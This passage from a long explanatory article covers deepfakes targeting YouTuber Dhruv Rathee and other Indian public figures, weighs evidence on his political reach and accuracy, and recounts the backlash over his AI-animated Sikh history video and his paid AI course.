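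Public figures also called real footage fake. A clip spread in which Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, said that Pakistan's spy agency had recruited more Hindus than Muslims in India. Doval said the clip was a deepfake, but Alt News traced it to a lecture he gave in 2014. Rebelo had already seen a few politicians try this during the 2024 campaign.

AI fakes have also targeted other political commentators on YouTube. Kumar (2025), in *Indian Journalists Sound Alarm Over Their AI Clones On YouTube*, found more than 40 channels that imitated well-known Hindi journalists by putting cloned voices over their real footage. YouTube suspended 21 of them after Kumar's outlet reported them. The channels' owners earned advertising money, and some charged for membership. One of the journalists, Abhisar Sharma, said people came to his real channel to abuse him for things the clones had said.

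Fakes now appear quickly. On 25 November 2026 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, attacked Congress at a rally in Karnataka. By 27 November a fake version was circulating in which he seemed to dismiss a corruption scandal over the purchase of Rafale fighter jets. Anika K (2026), in *Viral Video of Rajnath Singh Commenting on BJP’s ‘Rafale Scam’*, exposed it by finding the original footage, which was also how the Mandanna case had been settled three years earlier.

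### The avatars that praise Modi

That method failed with the clips of Rathee that NewsMeter investigated in April 2026, because AI had generated them from scratch. An X account called "Hindutva Knight" posted one in which he seems to say that Modi's government had eased a cooking-gas crisis before the shortage began. In another, posted by an Instagram account called "politics humour", he seems to praise the government's work on the railways. Two Modi fan accounts posted the same seven clips. None of the clips carried a warning that they were AI. NewsMeter also found that the fakes drew more engagement than the real footage on the same accounts.

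In these clips, Rathee's likeness explains a topic, as he does in his own videos, while screenshots of news reports and tweets appear as evidence. It then defends the government or attacks the opposition. The maker of the Maliwal call had tried to destroy Rathee's credibility, but these clips depend on it, because praise for Modi is more noteworthy from one of his best-known critics than from a fan account.

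The clips are not well made. The teeth are whiter and wider than Rathee's, the hands move stiffly, the fingers change shape, and the voice pauses in odd places and mispronounces words. The detector Hive Moderation rated both the picture and the sound of every clip more than 90 percent likely to be AI. NewsMeter also queried Google's Gemini, which listed three commercial avatar services as typical sources of such videos, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence. The flaws and the Hive scores together leave little doubt that the clips are synthetic, as does their content, which contradicts what Rathee has argued for years.

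NewsMeter is less reliable on the clips' effect. It calls them "easily identifiable" but later says that their opinionated style makes them harder to detect and more persuasive. It did not test either claim on viewers. High engagement doesn't show that the clips fooled viewers, because BJP supporters may enjoy watching a critic praise Modi while knowing it is a joke.

More clips followed, including one that appeared to show Rathee applauding West Bengal's new BJP government for finishing a Kolkata metro line in 120 hours. Work on the line had started but was not finished. The Quint reported that Hive rated the audio 98.4 percent likely to be AI speech, and that a second detector, from Hiya, gave it 1 out of 100, where a low score means a probable fake.

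NewsMeter showed that the clips it examined were synthetic and that pro-BJP accounts had spread them. It inferred a coordinated effort because the videos appear to come from the same AI model. But one person could have made them all, and fan pages often copy each other's posts, as the accounts that spread the Mandanna clip did. Shared administrators, payments or posts published in the same minute would be better evidence of coordination. NewsMeter reported none of these, and it did not connect any of the accounts to the BJP.

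## How the videos and Rathee's own use of AI were received

The people behind the AI avatars used the reputation Rathee had earned with his political videos. His videos on AI drew millions of viewers but hardly any published comment. In May 2025, his own use of AI got him into serious trouble over religion and history rather than deepfakes.

### Little comment on the AI videos

No known review, fact-check or academic study examines what Rathee says in his videos on AI. The Swaddle's *The People's YouTuber*, a long profile written just before the 2024 election results, covers his politics, his team and his views on caste. Its only mention of AI is that he sells a ChatGPT course.

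The profile says many of Rathee's videos explain how to do research or what a logical fallacy is. In it, the science journalist Sandhya Ramesh says his video on climate change could improve media literacy on that subject, but nobody seems to have tested whether it did.

Most of Rathee's admirers and critics were judging his election videos, and their opinions don't apply to what he says about AI. A viewer could, for example, think he was right about Modi but wrong about Q*.

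### Reach and votes in 2024

On 1 April 2024 Rathee released a video that called Modi a dictator and ended with an appeal to vote against him. The video had 37 million views by late August, according to Index on Censorship's *Modi’s plans to muzzle India’s internet* (2024). Another video, comparing Modi with India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, got about 11.5 million views in two days. Rathee told The Swaddle that his channel had gained five million subscribers in two months.

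On 18 April, with voting about to begin, Rathee opened channels in Tamil, Telugu, Bengali, Kannada and Marathi. The News Minute reported that they would carry dubbed versions of his Hindi videos, but not whether people or AI did the dubbing. He is unlikely to have used YouTube's own AI dubbing tool. YouTube had been testing it with a small group of creators since June 2023 and offered it to hundreds of thousands of channels only in December 2024, according to Business Today's *YouTube’s AI-powered dubbing, including Hindi language, is now available to many more* (2024). Rathee could have been in the test group, used another company's software or hired voice actors.

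The best survey evidence on Rathee's reach comes from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which asked Indians who use social media for news to name the people they pay most attention to there. He was among the people they named most often in its October 2025 list. The respondents were mostly educated, urban English speakers, so the survey can't show how well he reaches people who speak only Hindi. It also measured attention, and people can pay close attention to someone they disagree with.

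View counts are even less informative. They count plays, so one person can add several. People who already dislike Modi are more likely to click on a video that calls him a dictator, and if they then vote against him, the video may have changed nothing. A view also doesn't show that anyone remembered the facts or could spot a false claim the following week.

Measuring those things requires a comparison group. Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, created one during an election in Tamil Nadu by randomly inviting people to join WhatsApp groups run by political parties. Because the invitations were random, a prior interest in politics could not explain the results. Joining a group improved people's political knowledge and their ability to tell true news from false. It also pushed them towards the party that ran the group.

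No known study has tested Rathee's videos this way, but the same method would work. Researchers could take a sample of Hindi speakers, invite a random half to follow his channel, and test everyone a month later on telling real clips from fakes. Suppose 40 percent of the invited half started watching, nobody in the other half did, and the invited half scored 2 points higher on average. If the invitation made no difference to those who ignored it, the effect on those who watched would be 2 divided by 0.4, or 5 points.

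The election result can't settle the question either. Before the count, The Federal's *How political influencers like Dhruv Rathee took on BJP* (2024) noted that exit polls pointed to a big BJP majority. Modi's coalition then won 293 of 543 seats, a much narrower victory. Rathee may have contributed to the difference, but so may bad polling or grievances against the government. The Secretariat's *The Influence Of Influencers* compares looking for the effect of people like him to finding a needle in a haystack.

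### What his supporters value

Supporters argue that Rathee reaches people whom English-language journalism misses. Someone who reads only Hindi can't use a fact-check in English, and someone who gets news from videos may never see a long article in any language. Deccan Herald (2024) reported that his political videos were going viral in towns across the Hindi-speaking states, more so than speeches by the BJP's opponents, and were reaching people beyond his young fans. It credited his easy Hindi and direct style.

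Interviews with voters support this a little. In *Social media's impact on Indian politics*, Sircar and Aiyar quote a young Muslim man in Uttar Pradesh who said that if Congress won, "it will be because of Dhruv Rathee". A group of young men in Agra from the Jatavs, a Dalit caste, put him at the top of the people they follow. These are a few conversations in one state, but they are with the audience that supporters have in mind.

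Experts in exchange4media's *Did influencers play agents of change this election season?* (2024) credit Rathee and other influencers with offering counterpoints that mainstream outlets usually leave out. Dhanya Rajendran, who founded The News Minute, told The Swaddle that Rathee "makes stories travel". On this view, he brings existing reporting to a much larger audience.

### Partisanship and errors

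Hartosh Singh Bal, executive editor of The Caravan magazine, also accepts that Rathee relies on other people's reporting, but thinks this harms journalism. In The Swaddle, he complains that the reporters who did the work earn nothing from the videos' views. He calls the videos "fact-based propaganda in one direction", objecting to how Rathee selects facts that may themselves be right.

Rathee answers that he endorses no party, because "who knows how they will behave in the future?" His team says its principle is to speak against whoever holds power. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls him a Congress or AAP spokesman, but not to the charge that he is partisan against the BJP, since he openly asked people to vote Modi out.

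Usha Raman, who teaches media studies at the University of Hyderabad, worries that YouTubers like Rathee work without the checks of a news organisation. He has a team of 10 to 15 people, most of them uncredited. He says he keeps them anonymous because the government could target them to get at him. This fear is reasonable, given how often the authorities have gone after his videos, but the anonymity leaves viewers unable to find out who checks his facts.

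Other critics say Rathee neglects caste. Ritu, an anti-caste writer, points out that he covered the arrest of Delhi's upper-caste chief minister but ignored the arrest of Jharkhand's tribal chief minister. Rathee also used a casteist slur for Hindu nationalists in a short video. "I did not know that it was a casteist term," he told The Swaddle. He still doubted that the term was casteist, but said he had stopped using it. In response to the criticism that he neglects caste, he said he had made quite a few videos against casteism and had limited time.

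The corrections page on Dhruv Rathee's website lists six errors, most of them small. One video misplaced a decimal point, giving 153.8 billion miles instead of 15.38 billion. Another labelled the wrong eye muscles, and a third used a six-month-old figure for the Israelis killed in the Hamas attack. Many YouTubers publish no such list, but Rathee's covers only videos released since 1 January 2024, which excludes both of his big AI videos from 2023. Its latest entry is for video number 671, and he had reached number 649 by the end of the 2024 election, so the list probably stops within months of the election. It is therefore of little use for estimating how many mistakes he makes.

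Legal complaints are also a poor measure of his accuracy. In February 2023, he posted a 22-minute video that advised against packaged fruit juice, especially for children. Dabur, which makes the juice brand Real, sued him. In *Dabur India Limited vs Dhruv Rathee and Ors* (2023), a Calcutta High Court judge made a preliminary finding that the video had "specifically targeted, denigrated and discredited" the product, and gave him seven days to remove every reference to it. Rathee had no lawyer at that hearing. The judge accepted that the video's aim might be unobjectionable, and did not examine whether its health claims were true.

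The original video stayed up, and the court then ordered its removal from social media (Singh, 2023, *Calcutta High Court Directs Removal Of Dhruv Rathee's Fruit Juice Video*). The two sides settled in June 2024. Rathee agreed to show generic cartons instead, and Dabur dropped its objection to the rest of the video, so he could keep telling people not to drink the juice. *Dabur India Limited vs Dhruv Rathee and Ors* (Calcutta High Court, 2024) records that the court did not rule on disparagement or on his free-speech defence.

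In July 2024 Suresh Nakhua, a BJP spokesman in Mumbai, sued Rathee for defamation, alleging that Rathee had called him one of the party's "violent and abusive trolls". A Delhi court issued a summons, according to The Wire's *Losing Monopoly on the Narrative*. In October 2026, the month police detained Rathee before the Delhi protest, Amita Sachdeva announced a separate defamation suit over his video on Hindu deities. She said he had uploaded it again despite the government's order (Webindia123's *Defamation suit against Dhruv Rathee* (2026)).

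Some attacks on Rathee are themselves misinformation. In December 2025, posts on X accused him of making a video against the actor Janhvi Kapoor because she had spoken up for Hindus in Bangladesh. DigitEYE India found the claim false.

### Swati Maliwal's complaint

Maliwal's complaint was more serious than any of these. On 26 May 2024, four days after Rathee questioned her account of the assault, she wrote on X that leaders and volunteers of her own party, AAP, had run a campaign of character assassination against her. She said she had been getting rape and death threats, and that Rathee's "one-sided" video had made things worse. She also alleged that he had ignored her calls and messages, according to The Week's *Maliwal slams Dhruv Rathee* (2024). Lokmat Times' *Swati Maliwal Claims Receiving Rape and Death Threats* (2024) adds that she thought it shameful for "independent journalists"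 like him to act like AAP spokespersons.

The Swaddle later wrote that, according to Maliwal, the video "led to" the threats. In her own post, Maliwal first blamed the party's campaign, then Rathee for adding to it. Nobody has shown how many of the people who threatened her had watched his video.

Rathee was entitled to examine the case. Kejriwal's aide denied the assault and, as Logically Facts notes, had filed his own complaint accusing Maliwal of unauthorised entry and threats. But anyone who casts doubt on an alleged victim's story in front of millions of people ought to hear her side first, and Maliwal says she was trying to give hers to Rathee. Bal said he could not imagine any news organisation putting out such a video, though he also thought pro-government media had broken these norms long before Rathee did.

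The cloned phone call that spread that week exploited a real dispute. People who knew that Rathee had just defended AAP's side could more easily believe a recording in which he appeared to take the party's orders.

### The Sikh history video

In May 2025 Rathee published "The Sikh Warrior Who Terrified the Mughals", a video of about 25 minutes in which he stood in front of AI-generated animation. It began with the early life of Guru Gobind Singh, the tenth and last human Sikh guru, after the Mughals executed his father, then covered his battles with them and the loss of his four sons, known as the Sahibzadas. The second half was about Banda Singh Bahadur, a Hindu who converted to Sikhism under the guru's guidance and then fought the Mughals. Rathee also used the video to advertise a workshop on making similar videos, according to ThePrint's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee takes down video after backlash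 over AI depiction*.

Three Sikh institutions demanded its removal: the Akal Takht, the highest seat of Sikh temporal authority; the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), which manages Sikh shrines; and the Shiromani Akali Dal, a Punjab party. Their main objection was that nobody may depict the gurus at all. The SGPC's president, Harjinder Singh Dhami, said that the gurus, the Sahibzadas and their families "cannot be represented in human form or in films". The head of the Akal Takht, Giani Kuldeep Singh Gargaj, extended the prohibition to Sikh martyrs. The Week's *In soup for AI visuals of Sikh gurus Dhruv Rathee takes down* reports that Gargaj also planned to meet technical experts to draw up a policy against such AI animation.

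The SGPC cited its existing ban. In 2003 it passed a resolution against actors playing the gurus, and in 2019 a sub-committee extended this to animation. Before the extension, the SGPC had allowed an animated film about Guru Gobind Singh's sons in 2014 and let government vans show it across Punjab in 2016. Dharam Singh, the author of an encyclopedia of Sikhism, told ThePrint that the SGPC had become too strict, since that film had taught young people about the sons' sacrifice. But he also thought it had to respect the growing number of Sikhs who object to such images.

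This objection did not depend on AI, since hand-drawn animation of the same scenes would have broken the same rule. However, the SGPC's general secretary, Gurcharan Singh Grewal, did object to the technology, saying that Sikhs do not need AI-generated content to understand or preserve their history (Moudgil, 2025, *SGPC Slams YouTuber Dhruv Rathee Over His AI Video On Sikh Gurus*).

Critics also alleged historical errors. Amarjit Singh, a professor at Guru Nanak Dev University in Amritsar, told ThePrint that the video showed the Panj Piare, the first five Sikhs initiated into the Khalsa, wearing plumes that only the gurus wore. He also said it coloured the Sikh war flags green and got the order of events in Banda Singh Bahadur's life wrong. Some of his other objections concerned reverence more than fact, such as that the video showed the young guru in tears and called the Guru Granth Sahib,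 the Sikh scripture, a book.

Mistakes like the plumes and flags are easy to make with AI animation, because an image generator fills in headgear and flags even if no one has researched what they should look like. Nobody has established whether the software or Rathee's team chose these details, but either way he was responsible for checking them before publishing.

The BJP joined the demands for removal and criminal action, and the body that manages Delhi's Sikh shrines sent a complaint to the police. Rathee deleted the video on 19 May. He said that many viewers had wanted it to stay, but some felt strongly that any animated depiction of the gurus "conflicts with their beliefs". He said he did not want a political or religious controversy over what he called an effort to tell the stories of Indian heroes "in a new educational format". His statement did not mention the alleged errors, and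 deleting the video left viewers who had already seen it with no correction.

Unlike with the Mandanna deepfake, no viewer could have mistaken the video for real footage, because it showed a man who died in 1708. Rathee was also advertising lessons in how to make such animation. OECD's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee Pulls AI-Generated Sikh History Video After Religious Outcry* lists the case in a database of harm from AI because of the religious offence. The database's labels are AI-generated and inconsistent, and they class some news stories about the video as an "AI incident" and others as background. A rule that required AI labels would not have satisfied the SGPC, because the video would still have depicted a guru.

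### Selling lessons in AI

Rathee kept selling AI lessons after the row. ThePrint's *Dhruv Rathee has an AI course* (2026) describes his advertisement for the third edition of his AI Masterclass, an online workshop in Hindi on 2 August 2026. In it, he calls out to an AI-generated tiger named Sheru, changes the background with a snap of his fingers and makes a bird appear on his hand. He tells viewers that "obviously, this isn't real" and calls it "the magic of AI."

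The three-and-a-half-hour workshop cost 499 rupees, marked down from 1,799. It was advertised as covering more than 20 tools, which leaves about ten minutes for each. Participants would learn to make videos, images and presentations, and to use AI for research and productivity, but ThePrint's account of the syllabus doesn't mention how to recognise a fake.

Rathee arguably has a conflict of interest, though ThePrint didn't accuse him of one. He tells millions of people that AI may take their jobs, then sells them a course in the tools he calls "most important" for their careers. That gives him a reason to exaggerate what the tools can do and to soften his criticism of the companies that make them.

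In his defence, someone can warn about AI and also teach people to use it. People who have used AI to make a tiger appear in their own living room may be slower to believe the next astonishing clip. Rathee sells the course openly under his own name, so viewers can take his financial interest into account. He also continued to criticise AI while selling the course, as in the December 2025 video on whether ChatGPT weakens memory.

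Still, Rathee has a financial interest in what people believe about AI, even though he is open about it. That is a good reason to check his claims about jobs against someone who isn't selling a course, though it doesn't make his warnings false. The conflict matters less for deepfakes, because he has hardly warned about them. The course could even help with deepfakes if he spent one of its three and a half hours on tracing a clip to its source.
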